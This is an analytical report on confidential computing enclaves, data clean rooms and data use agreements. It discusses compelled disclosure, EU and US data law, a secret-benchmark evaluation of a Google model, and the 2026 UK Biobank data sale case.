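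AMD similarly excludes some attacks that need no physical access. A program's pattern of activity, such as how long it takes, can reveal secrets even if nobody can read its memory. In *SNPeek*, its response to research on such leaks, AMD says the techniques were already known and outside what its enclaves are meant to prevent. It has added some protections to its newer chips.

Participants also depend on the chip maker's competence. According to ANSSI, attackers have regularly bypassed these protections in the ten years since they appeared, and none of the main systems had undergone the standard international security evaluation by October 2025. Updates can fix some flaws, and a participant can refuse to send data to a chip that hasn't been updated. Trask and colleagues add that the chip maker's own software is identical for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim.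 NCSC thinks that a cloud company and a chip maker would find it extremely difficult to collude, and harder still to keep their collusion secret.

Some systems do provide evidence of custody. Rezabek's team links the enclave's report to a second security chip in the same machine, which holds a certificate issued by the cloud company. Anyone checking the report can then tell that the machine belongs to that company. The team got this working on Google Cloud with Intel processors. Intel has proposed a simpler scheme in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but according to the forum post, the tools were not yet available. In a third scheme, human witnesses confirm which provider controls each machine. This avoids relying on the provider's word, but checking thousands of processors this way is slow.

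Knowing who has custody helps, but participants also need a reason to trust the custodian. Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, which uses enclaves, assume that a cloud company would not tamper with its own machines because the damage to its reputation would far outweigh any gain. This seems reasonable when the company has thousands of customers and the dataset is ordinary. The assumption is weaker if the secret is extraordinarily valuable or the company doesn't expect anyone to find out.

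### How guards, employment contracts and criminal law fill the gap

In a commercial data centre, guards and the law provide much of the protection that chip makers don't promise. Google says its sites have biometric checks, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection, and that security teams watch each site around the clock. It also says it physically destroys storage devices so that nobody can recover their data. Few employees ever get inside, according to the title of Wong (2020), *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*. These are the company's own descriptions, and they may not apply in full to the servers it keeps in other companies' data centres.

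Guards are less useful against technicians who are authorised to be there. Google (2024) plans for attackers who already have legitimate access to the server floor, and adds controls between entering the room and reaching a machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, mention vetting technicians and restricting entry as ways to secure a data centre, but say that the highest level of trust requires more.

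Employment contracts help deter people who have already passed the guards. A technician who opens a machine without authorisation risks her career for data she may not know how to sell. The participant can't enforce her contract but still benefits from it, because the company has its own reasons to punish her.

Criminal law applies to an intruder who never signed a contract, and it can deter a technician who has too little money to pay damages. In the United States, stealing a trade secret can carry up to ten years in prison. Police can also search a house and seize copied files, which might recover a secret before it spreads. Tampering with a server in a guarded building is hard to hide, because it would probably involve several people, any of whom might leave traces or report the others.

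These safeguards work much better against individual employees than against their employer. The guards take orders from the company and would presumably admit a technician it sent to tamper with a machine. A whistleblower could still expose the plan and a prosecutor could charge the managers, but only if the police and courts were independent of the company. They would not be independent if a rival state had custody of the machines and controlled the company, the police and the courts.

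### When a government orders disclosure

A government can compel disclosure, for example with a search warrant, so it may not need to break in. Some orders also forbid the recipient to tell its customers. Eisoldt and colleagues note that the US CLOUD Act can require a provider to disclose data it stores in any country. They suspect that such duties are one reason cloud companies keep so much control over their confidential computing services.

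An enclave can matter when an order is served on the cloud company, but not when it is served on the developer, which has its own copy of the weights. A cloud company can comply fairly easily if it runs ordinary machines, because its administrators can read the memory, but if it runs enclaves, it would have to defeat its own security to produce anything readable.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, argues in remarks quoted by the forum post that the technology's real purpose is to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the need to trust the operator, because no security layer is perfect. She also thinks ordering staff to steal from customers would make no business sense for a cloud company, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

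The post calls this framing honest but objects that it relies on one legal and business system. Deterrents to theft protect customers if the government has to justify its demands to a court and the company has the means to resist. In a country where the government can order both the theft and the silence, staff cannot safely report it to anyone, and the company may fear the government more than it fears losing customers. The argument therefore seems sound for ordinary criminal investigations in countries with independent courts, but weaker for an intelligence agency that badly wants a specific secret.

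The author suggests that a government might get data out of an enclave by combining two orders, neither of which would be enough alone. One would make the cloud company intercept data around the enclave, and the other would make the chip maker hand over the keys. The author admits that this is speculative, because it assumes that chip makers keep the keys they put into their processors. The post's example is the national security letter, an American demand for records that usually comes with a gag order. But American law limits these letters to records such as subscriber and billing details, so getting the contents of an enclave would require a different kind of order.

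If five operators in different countries run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But if all five hold the secret, a government needs to compel only one of them to get it. Splitting the secret so that no operator holds all of it would help, but the calculation would run more slowly.

The customer's remaining protections are the legal limits on what a government may demand and the operator's willingness to challenge an order, which AWS promises its European customers. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, finds that confidential computing is not enough by itself to meet the requirements on exposure to non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French standard for trusted cloud providers.

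### The double-blind test of a Google model

In 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe was the first test in which one organisation's proprietary AI model and another's closed benchmark both stayed secret. In 2024, the UK's AI safety institute, the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software group OpenMined had run a trial with five sample questions and GPT-2, a model that anyone can download. That trial showed that the procedure could work, but nothing valuable was at risk.

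The new test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 AI chip, both with confidential computing switched on. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran the test with MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. They used questions meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other harms, drawn from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

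Google kept the model's weights and the code that runs it secret. The evaluators kept their questions secret from Google. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff judged them, so the hardware could not stop AVERI from misusing what it read. Google had to rely on AVERI's promises and reputation to prevent such misuse.

#### The code that AVERI could not inspect

Google's code did not meet the procedure's condition for blacking out parts, because it used proprietary functions as well as publicly available ones. The team decided that replacing the proprietary functions would take too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the enclave's automatic check could not cover the rest. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

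This was a significant concession, because the unread code belonged to Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions. The check is meant to prevent a hidden function from copying the questions out of the enclave. Nothing suggests that Google included such a function, but AVERI had to trust that it hadn't. Imamura's automated audits might have reduced the problem by checking Google's code without revealing it, if they could handle software of that size.

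#### Google's place in the verification

In the test, the participants also departed from the procedure by relying on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, instead of each verifying it independently. The paper acknowledges that this increased the trust placed in Google.

Google also supplied the operating system inside the enclave. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody else can build an identical copy, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. So an evaluator could check that the machine was running the system Google had published, but could not independently confirm that it was built from the public source code.

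Google therefore owned the model, ran the machine and verified the evidence. Half of the paper's 30 authors also work there. Google risked little by uploading its weights, since they never left its own cloud, but the evaluators were hiding their questions from the company that controlled the machine. The enclave would still have made it hard for a curious Google engineer to read the questions. If Google as a company had wanted them, the evaluators' main protection would have been their agreements with it and its fear of a scandal. Google had some reason not to look, because a good score is less convincing if people suspect that the developer saw the questions.

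Eisoldt and colleagues observe that companies pooling data often worry more about one another than about the cloud company, which they regard as neutral. In this test the cloud company, Google, was also a participant. Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat. An independent cloud company would have suited AVERI better, but Google would have had to send its weights to another company's machines, perhaps a competitor's.

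#### Why lawyers and reviewers took longer than the computers

Trask and colleagues estimate that the enclave reduced computing performance by less than 5 per cent, which left legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The 2024 trial had the same problem. Their paper does not report how many hours either task took, so it is hard to tell which caused more of the delay.

The authors hope that standard software will eventually make the checks almost automatic, like a web browser's padlock symbol for a secure connection. This could shorten code review considerably, because a reviewer who has checked a standard test program would not need to read it again for the next model. It would simplify the legal agreements less, because AVERI and the next developer would still have to settle who may read the model's answers, what they may publish, and what happens if either side breaks the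 agreement.

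## Does using a clean room or enclave change a company's legal duties?

Companies that share data also owe duties to people who didn't sign the contracts, such as the patients and customers whose records are shared. An enclave can reduce a duty only if the duty depends on what someone can do with the data. Duties under European privacy law often depend on this, while those under American consumer law mostly don't. An American national security rule takes technical protection into account for some transactions but not others.

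### Unlawful sharing and false claims in the United States

In November 2024, FTC staff warned companies that a clean room does not make an unlawful disclosure lawful. If a company would break the law by sending customers' health details to an advertiser, it also breaks the law by disclosing them through a clean room. The agency had already brought cases about ordinary disclosures, accusing two digital health companies, BetterHelp and GoodRx, of giving advertisers sensitive health information without users' knowledge.

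The staff thought clean rooms could even make matters worse. A clean room lets two companies compare their customer records, and one can then buy exactly the records that fill gaps in its profiles. This protects the seller, which hands over only what the buyer paid for, but not the people in the records. A clean room also adds another place where data can leak.

The FTC staff added that companies are responsible for false claims about their technology. In 2014 Snapchat settled allegations that it had misrepresented its disappearing messages, and in 2020 Zoom settled allegations that it had overstated the security of its encryption. An operator that advertised a sealed enclave while its employees could access the data inside could face a similar case. The liability cap in its contracts would not protect it, because the FTC enforces a statute and isn't a party to those contracts. Because both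 cases settled, neither shows how a court would judge a claim about an enclave.

AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* reports a mixed reply from clean room companies. Matt Karasick of LiveRamp agreed that a clean room guarantees nothing by itself. But he objected to describing clean rooms as a way of sharing data because, he said, their purpose is to let companies analyse records without sharing them. He added that a properly used clean room leaves an audit trail proving that it enforced its rules. Lauren Wetzel, who runs InfoSum, said that a service without privacy protection by default isn't a true clean room.

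Karasick's objection is fair when a clean room releases only totals, but not when one company buys selected records. An audit trail can show that both companies kept to their rules, but the rules may allow something unlawful. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group that had asked the FTC to investigate, called clean rooms a tactic for convincing uninformed regulators that companies have protected people's privacy.

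AdExchanger notes that the statement is a staff blog post, not an enforcement action, and that it carries no commissioner's name. The post explains how the staff read existing law and creates no new duties.

### When coded data count as personal data in Europe

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, information about a person who is identified or could be. Organisations often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, a technique called pseudonymisation. If the coded records aren't personal data for a recipient without the key, that recipient has no GDPR duties for them.

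The EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out the test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer had visited German government websites that logged his IP address, the number assigned to his internet connection. The government could not link the number to his name, but his internet provider could. The court held that the address was personal data if the government had a legal way to get his name, for instance after a cyberattack. According to SCL's *Breyer*, a commentary for technology lawyers, the court also accepted that a person is not identifiable if identifying them is illegal or would take disproportionate effort, so that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

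A legal right to obtain the key makes coded data more likely to count as personal data, while a legal ban on identifying people makes it less likely.

The court applied this test to coded data in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of them, each marked with a random 33-digit code, to the accounting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could match a code to a person.

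Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte might receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, took their side, arguing that coded data are personal data as long as a key exists somewhere. The case arose under a separate law for EU institutions, but the court interprets that law's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

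The court rejected the supervisor's argument. It held that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the people who wrote them in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other data. An enclave could help with both conditions, because a recipient could run its analysis without seeing individual records or copying them into its own database.

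The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. The SRB also had to tell commenters about the potential recipients of their comments. That duty arose when it collected the comments, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone, as the court explains in a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The court sent the case back to the lower court for a new decision.

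A recipient can also lose its exemption by passing the data on. If Deloitte gave the comments to a company that could identify their authors, the comments would be personal data for that company and for the purposes of the transfer.

### Why a law counts for more than a contract

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a data use agreement that forbids a recipient to identify anyone does not count as a ban by law, even if it is binding, because the parties can revise or ignore it. Such a contractual ban can only supplement technical protection, and it should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. The EDPB brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and its draft was open for public comment until 30 October.

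The board assumes that people generally obey the law, but would drop that assumption if there were evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. The evidence might be that nobody enforces a ban, that people gain by breaking it, that the data are poorly protected, or that people have broken the ban in similar situations.

In one of the board's examples, a media company plans to share coded information with a local authority and keeps the key on its own poorly secured servers. The law forbids the authority from breaking into those servers, so the information is anonymous for the authority. But hackers outside the EU, whom EU law does not effectively restrain, might intercept the information and steal the key, so the same information is personal data for them. The board adds that foreign intelligence agencies may sometimes be relevant, because the laws that limit domestic agencies may not limit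 them.

The board is also wary of arguments that someone has no motive to identify people. Motives change, and a company may identify someone by accident or because an outsider forces it to. But regulators should consider the risks a wrongdoer would run. A cloud company could therefore point to the damage a scandal would do to its business, but could not rely much on its lack of interest in the data.

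A dispute about Google's search records shows how hard it is to apply this consistently. EU competition law requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised records of users' searches and clicks. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the European Data Protection Board called the click data "highly unique" but accepted anonymisation that relied partly on contracts. Peter Craddock, a Brussels lawyer, argues that the board held the European Commission to a looser standard than it set for everyone else two months later.

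Talus (2026), the board's chair, warned the Commission that the comments were "highly contextual" and that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. The Commission can impose binding measures on Google and monitor them, whereas participants in an ordinary clean room usually have to enforce their own agreement. The Commission's powers partly answer Craddock's objection, although a binding order does not make the click data less distinctive.

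The definition of personal data may still change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that data should not count as personal merely because someone could use them to identify a person. EDPB and EDPS (2026) jointly urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it went against the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the definition. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stop being personal, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

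The member states sided with the regulators. Their negotiating position, announced in October 2026, kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not yet done, so the court's test still applies.

### What a cloud company owes for data it cannot read

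The Swiss cybersecurity centre's argument that a cloud provider isn't responsible for data it can't access would probably fail in the EU. When a company processes data for a customer, the EDPB asks whether the data are personal from the customer's perspective, not the company's. A hospital can identify its own patients, so their records count as personal data for the cloud company it hires, apparently even if an enclave prevents that company from reading them.

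The board reasons that organisations could otherwise avoid their duties by outsourcing the work. The cloud company therefore has its own legal duties, including a duty to keep the data secure. By contrast, when an independent research institute receives coded records and decides how to use them, the board considers whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

The draft also makes an exception for organisations that can't access or process the data and have no meaningful connection to anyone who can. A chip maker might qualify, but a cloud company that runs the hospital's enclave probably would not, because it processes the data and works for the hospital.

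### Where the US government stops accepting promises

The US Justice Department issued the rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* in January 2025. It is meant to keep large collections of Americans' personal data away from "countries of concern", which include China and Russia, and from "covered persons", broadly the companies and people under those countries' control. The data covered includes health, financial, genetic, biometric and location data. The rule still applies if names are removed or the data is encrypted.

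The rule took effect in April 2025, and an enforcement grace period ended that July, according to McDermott's *Navigating DOJ's Final Rule on Preventing Access to Bulk US Sensitive Data* (2025). Leaving aside exemptions and special licences, the rule treats the main kinds of dealing as follows.

| Dealing | Other party | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Selling data or licensing access to them | A country of concern or covered person | Banned |
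| Any dealing that gives access to bulk genetic and related biological data | A country of concern or covered person | Banned |
| Hiring a supplier, employing someone or accepting an investment | A country of concern or covered person | Allowed with technical and organisational safeguards |
| Selling data or licensing access to them | Any other foreign party | Allowed if the buyer promises by contract not to resell the data to a country of concern or covered person |

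#### Dealings that no safeguard makes lawful

The ban on selling data could easily cover a clean room. It extends to licences and similar commercial deals in which the recipient did not collect the data directly from the individuals, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *What DOJ Expects From Bulk Data Transfer Compliance Program*. If an American retailer charged a Chinese advertiser to query its customers' location records, the advertiser might argue that it received only totals and never had access to the records.

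An example in the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, suggests that this argument would fail if the advertiser could work back from the totals to individuals. In the example, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' sensitive data, and the chatbot can reproduce some of the data. Licensing it to covered persons is illegal even if the licence has no terms on access to the data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that users could extract them. A retailer that knew its clean room's filters were weak would be in a similar position.

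#### Dealings that need technical safeguards

In deals with suppliers, employees and investors, the American company must follow security requirements written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* requires safeguards that prevent covered persons from getting data that are "linkable, identifiable, unencrypted, or decryptable using commonly available technology". These safeguards include access controls, encryption and a process for dealing with security flaws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CISA Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions under Executive Order 14117*.

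An American insurer could therefore hire a Chinese-owned company to maintain its software, as long as the contractor couldn't get usable patient records. An enclave might help, but it would be much less convincing as a safeguard if the contractor also held the machines and could tamper with them. In that case, the insurer would have to show that the contractor couldn't access the data with commonly available tools.

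#### Dealings that need only a promise

The US government accepts a contractual promise when an American company sells data to a foreign buyer, such as a German research firm, that has no ties to a country of concern. The contract must bar the buyer from reselling the data to a country of concern or covered person, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern*. The seller must also report known or suspected breaches to the government. This is a fairly weak safeguard against secret resale, because the seller may never learn of it.

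Even if a Chinese buyer signed the same contract and meant to keep it, the US government would not accept the promise. The Department of Justice says it restricts these classes of transactions because they may give countries of concern access to the data. A company can't reliably promise to keep data from a government that can order it to hand the data over. If that government took the data itself, sovereign immunity would generally prevent the American seller from suing it.

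The US government thus does not accept a contract as protection when a rival state could make the other party break it. In those cases it permits some dealings, but only if technology keeps the data out of reach. It bans sales of the data outright, presumably because buyers normally need to use the data, and safeguards that hid it completely would leave them little to buy.

The rule covers personal data and data related to the US government, so it would not automatically prevent an American developer from letting a Chinese institute test its model. The chatbot example could still apply if the model can reproduce bulk personal data from its training. The rule is only indirect evidence of what governments would accept from each other, because it regulates private companies and American officials may be stricter with their own secrets.

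### When an enclave reduces a duty

An enclave can remove a duty, help a company meet one, or make no difference, even within a single project. Suppose a French hospital puts coded patient records into an enclave for an independent research institute to analyse. The first three rows of the table apply to this project, and the rest apply to American companies.

| Duty | Effect of the enclave | Reason |
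|---|---|---|
| The institute's privacy duties for the coded records | May remove them | The records may not be personal data for an institute that can't identify the patients |
| The hospital's duty to keep the records secure | Helps to meet it | The hospital has the key, so the records are still personal data in its hands |
| The hospital's duty to tell patients who may receive their data | None | The duty arises when the hospital collects the data |
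| An American insurer's duty to keep records from a Chinese-owned contractor | Helps to meet it | The insurer may hire the contractor only if safeguards keep usable data from it |
| An American company's duty not to sell bulk health data to a Chinese buyer | None | The ban also covers coded and encrypted data |
| An American company's duty to describe its protection honestly | None | A false claim about an enclave can itself break the law |

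The institute's exemption may not last. The EDPB warns that identifying people tends to get easier as techniques improve and more data become available. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, the records become personal data again and the institute is accountable for what it does with them. Even if the institute changed nothing, a newly discovered flaw in the chip could have the same effect if it let the institute see the patients' names.

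## How often are data use agreements broken, and what happens then?

A data use agreement protects data only if the recipient follows it, and nobody knows how often recipients break these agreements. The owner usually can't see how the data are used after sharing them, so it tends to learn of a breach only when the data turn up somewhere they shouldn't be.

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site were offering volunteers' records from UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 people. Someone had taken the records from the charity's cloud platform. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the incident in detail. All five committee members already sat on the charity's other committees, and the charity's general counsel acted as secretary, so this was not an outside inquiry. But an independent risk expert contributed, and the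 committee admits several failures.

The platform was a cloud service on which approved researchers analysed one charity's data, rather than an enclave shared by rivals. The people who took the records used accounts that were allowed to read them, and an enclave would not have stopped someone with a researcher's password. The case therefore tests a contract and a set of download controls, but provides little evidence about confidential computing.

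### What the hospitals had promised

Every institution that wants UK Biobank's data must sign the charity's standard contract without negotiating the terms. The July 2022 version is UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022). The Chinese hospitals in this case may have signed a different version, but the committee describes the same central promises.

The institution may use the data only for its approved project, and must not sell them, share them or try to identify anyone in them. It must report a suspected security incident within 24 hours. When the project ends, it must destroy the data and confirm this in writing. It must also vet any company it hires to process the data. The agreement cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data without their consent, as an example of a company that would fail the vetting.

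On paper, the financial penalty is much tougher than anything AWS accepts. Each side's liability is normally capped at the fees the institution pays for access, but the cap does not apply if an institution passes data to an unauthorised person, tries to identify a volunteer or causes a security incident. A hospital that sold the data could therefore have to compensate UK Biobank for its whole loss. That loss might be hard to value in money, because much of the harm is to the volunteers' trust, and the volunteers have no rights under the agreement.

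The provisions for checking compliance are weaker. The project's lead researcher confirms once a year that the project is complying. UK Biobank can carry out an audit at most once a year, and only if it reasonably believes that a security breach or other serious incident has occurred, so a well-concealed breach would not trigger an audit.

The agreement also binds the institution, not its staff. The lead researcher signs only to confirm having read it. UK Biobank therefore depends on each hospital to control the people who use the data, including anyone who borrows a colleague's account.

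### How an anonymous email exposed the sale

On 14 April, an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace where consumers sell to one another. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings that mentioned the charity, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer the records of individual volunteers.

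UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, and had other controls meant to detect exposed data. Neither the company nor the controls had flagged any of the listings. The independent risk expert thinks the charity might never have found out without the email.

UK Biobank could trace the listings fairly quickly once it knew about them. It replaces volunteers' names with codes and gives each project its own set, so a few codes in a screenshot can reveal which project received the data. For the first listing, staff posed as a buyer and got screenshots from the seller. For the third, a contractor obtained a sample of the data.

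| Listing | Where the codes led | The hospital's explanation | UK Biobank's response by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login | Banned the hospital and obtained confirmation that the project had deleted its data |
| Second | The screenshot led to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with China-Japan Union Hospital. The dataset itself led to Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None that accounts for the screenshot | Banned the first two hospitals and wrote to the third |
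| Third | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account | Banned the hospital and began closing its projects |

The codes identify a project but not the person who took the data, which complicated the case of the second listing. Beijing Chao-Yang's lead researcher contacted the seller, examined the dataset and reported that it was not the hospital's. UK Biobank checked a copy and agreed, but could not explain how codes from the hospital's project had got into the advertisement. It kept the ban in place while it investigated.

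For the other two listings, UK Biobank relied on what the hospitals told it. The committee acknowledges that the charity had little opportunity to verify these accounts, and that it doesn't know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit.

A second anonymous tip arrived on 25 April, after the story became public. It concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but couldn't link the informant's sample dataset to any project.

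UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. According to the British minister who announced the breach to Parliament, it believes this because "the vendor", apparently Alibaba, did not think there had been any purchases (Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026)). This is weak evidence, because sellers could have agreed a sale where Alibaba would not see it. Xianyu can't deliver data itself, so sellers deliver it through other channels, such as online storage. UK Biobank's contractor obtained a sample, so at least one seller was willing to release some data.

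### How the records left the platform

Until 2024, most researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data and worked on their own computers. The main exception was whole genome sequences, which were too large to distribute that way. In mid-2024, UK Biobank began requiring nearly all new work to be done on its Research Analysis Platform, where it marked its own files as non-downloadable.

Researchers still had to download their results, since journals require them for publication, and the platform did not check what those files contained. Someone could copy volunteers' records into a new file and download it as if it were a result. The committee believes the people behind all three listings did something like this. The rules forbade it, and researchers completed training before getting access, but no technical control prevented it.

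UK Biobank follows a widely used British framework called the Five Safes, which covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. To check outputs, it relied on reviewing researchers' publications. Such a review can catch a table that reveals too much about a small group of patients, but not a file the researcher never publishes. The company that runs the platform also looked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened.

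The charity knew about this gap. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the English health service, that GP records would stay off the platform until it could check outputs. The platform already held other health records. UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it had decided to build an automated system. It was still looking for suppliers when the listings appeared.

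One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls the move to the platform the most important change, because the old system's weakness was that it was "built on trust". That criticism fits the downloads before 2024, but these records left through the platform, so keeping data in one place helps only if someone also checks what goes out.

### Why it took two governments to remove the listings

UK Biobank had contracts with the hospitals but none with Alibaba or, as far as is known, with the sellers. By Friday 17 April, it had written to three Chinese institutions and to Alibaba's address for removal requests. It also hired a Chinese law firm to send notices about any listings that remained.

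On Monday 20 April, it asked the British government for help. By the next morning, every listing it had reported to the government seemed to be gone. When a few new ones appeared, Alibaba removed those too, then set up automatic searches for others. Murray thanked the Chinese government for the "speed and seriousness" of its help.

Alibaba might eventually have acted on the charity's request alone, since only a weekend passed between that request and the government's. But going to court would almost certainly have been slower. Under the 2022 agreement, disputes go to the English courts after negotiation and mediation, which take about ten weeks if each stage runs its full length. UK Biobank could have asked an English judge for an urgent order, but it would still have had to enforce that order against sellers and a company in China.

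The quick removal depended on both governments wanting it. China had little obvious reason to protect a postgraduate selling foreign medical records, and it had some reason to preserve its hospitals' access to foreign data. It might have been much less helpful if one of its own agencies had taken the records.

### Who paid for the breach

The main penalty was a ban on four hospitals. UK Biobank also said it would close all the approved projects at two of them, Second Xiangya and Tongji. Under the 2022 agreement, it can also report a serious breach to the lead researcher's funders and to regulators. Losing access to one of the world's largest health datasets hurts a research hospital, which gives other hospitals a reason to watch who uses their accounts.

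The individuals seem to have been punished less severely. The postgraduate at Second Xiangya had to delete the data, but the committee mentions no other punishment for that person or the temporary employee at Tongji, and no claim for damages. The criminal investigations team at Britain's privacy regulator began examining whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence under data protection law, though it may have difficulty reaching a suspect in China.

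Researchers who had done nothing wrong also lost access. On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone at the British government's request and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. The closure stopped analyses that were still running, and some researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and delays to funded work. UK Biobank later extended every project by six months.

Few volunteers withdrew from UK Biobank after the attempted sale. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers it could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. The final number may be higher, because 109 people had yet to decide. Earlier press stories about researchers in China using the data had led to a similar number of withdrawals, 166.

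### New controls and a slow reopening

UK Biobank's chief executive told volunteers that the charity initially planned to limit the size of files leaving the platform and check them daily for suspicious behaviour (Collins, in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*). A size limit makes it harder to take the whole dataset, but a fairly small file can still hold the diagnoses of many people. The charity later decided to keep the platform closed until it had stronger controls.

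Under the later plan, every file must pass through an airlock, a holding area where it is checked before it can leave. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that similar controls will cover uploads from untrusted sources. At first, researchers will be able to work on the platform but not download anything. According to Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system should take over by early 2027. The committee's schedule has the automated checker ready slightly later, between April and June 2027.

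The checker will have to look for more than tables of patients. The committee warns that an AI model trained on volunteers' records might reproduce them when prompted. A researcher could present such a model as a legitimate result, and the records would be much harder to spot in its weights than in a spreadsheet.

UK Biobank had hoped to begin reopening in September but missed that date. On 22 October, Collins announced that an outside security company had found the platform met its security requirements. On 13 November, the Chinese news organisation Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that the charity was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. By early December, the University of Manchester was inviting researchers to a session on the "staged reopening" (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). New projects have to wait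 longer, because UK Biobank has stopped taking applications and aims to resume in late 2026.

UK Biobank will restore access only if an institution is up to date with training and annual reports and has deleted the data from finished projects. This lets UK Biobank put pressure on institutions without going to court, but the pressure is much weaker on those that no longer need the data.

### Why the breach rate is unknown

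Many confirmations of deletion were missing well before the listings appeared. Between 2012 and mid-2024, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and researchers on more than 4,000 projects did so. About 700 institutions whose agreements have ended have not confirmed that they deleted the data.

The apparent breach rate depends heavily on which failures one counts.

| What counts as a breach | Number known | Compared with | Share |
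|---|---|---|---|
| A project's data or codes appeared in a sale listing | 4 projects | More than 4,000 projects that downloaded data | About 0.1 per cent |
| An institution did not confirm deletion | About 700 institutions | About 1,500 institutions allowed to download data | Nearly half |

Both comparisons are rough. The first uses the old downloads as a guide to the size of the whole programme, although the listed data came from the platform. The second assumes that the 700 institutions are among the 1,500. If they are, the share among institutions that were due to confirm would be higher, because some projects are still running and have nothing to confirm yet.

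A missing confirmation breaks the agreement, but it may mean only that a researcher changed jobs and nobody answered the email. In another example, an NHS England audit found that UK Biobank, a charity that receives health records from NHS England, had departed from its agreement in two ways. One was that its documents left out the duty to notify NHS England immediately of a security incident. A simple count of breaches would give this omission the same weight as the sale of volunteers' records.

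Careless leaks fall between these extremes. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have accidentally posted volunteers' data with it on public sites such as GitHub. UK Biobank tries to get these files removed, but other people may already have copied them. Collins now warns that posting data this way is a material breach and will lead to sanctions.

#### Breaches that nobody finds

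Any count leaves out undiscovered breaches. If UK Biobank finds one sale in ten, the four projects linked to the listings would suggest about 40 such projects in all, and if it finds one in a hundred, about 400. There is no way to tell from the case which figure is closer. UK Biobank's monitoring caught none of the three listings, even though they were advertised on a public website. A private sale, or a laboratory that kept its copy for another project, would be much harder to find.

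The committee's figure for identification has the same weakness, because it covers only known cases. UK Biobank knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their cooperation, which the committee expresses as fewer than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. Someone who identified a volunteer to embarrass or blackmail them would be unlikely to report it to the charity, so the true number could be higher.

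#### Audits that follow suspicion

Audits can find breaches that nobody has reported, but they give a reliable breach rate only if the auditor picks recipients at random. Under the 2022 agreement, UK Biobank audits institutions it already suspects. Suppose it audited 20 of them and found breaches at 15. The rate among suspects would be 75 per cent, but we could infer very little from it about the other institutions.

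Audits can also miss breaches. The agreement requires reasonable notice (which can be immediate after a serious incident), and a laboratory with a few days' warning can delete old files or close shared accounts. Published counts of breaches found in audits can therefore be too high or too low, and readers usually can't tell which.

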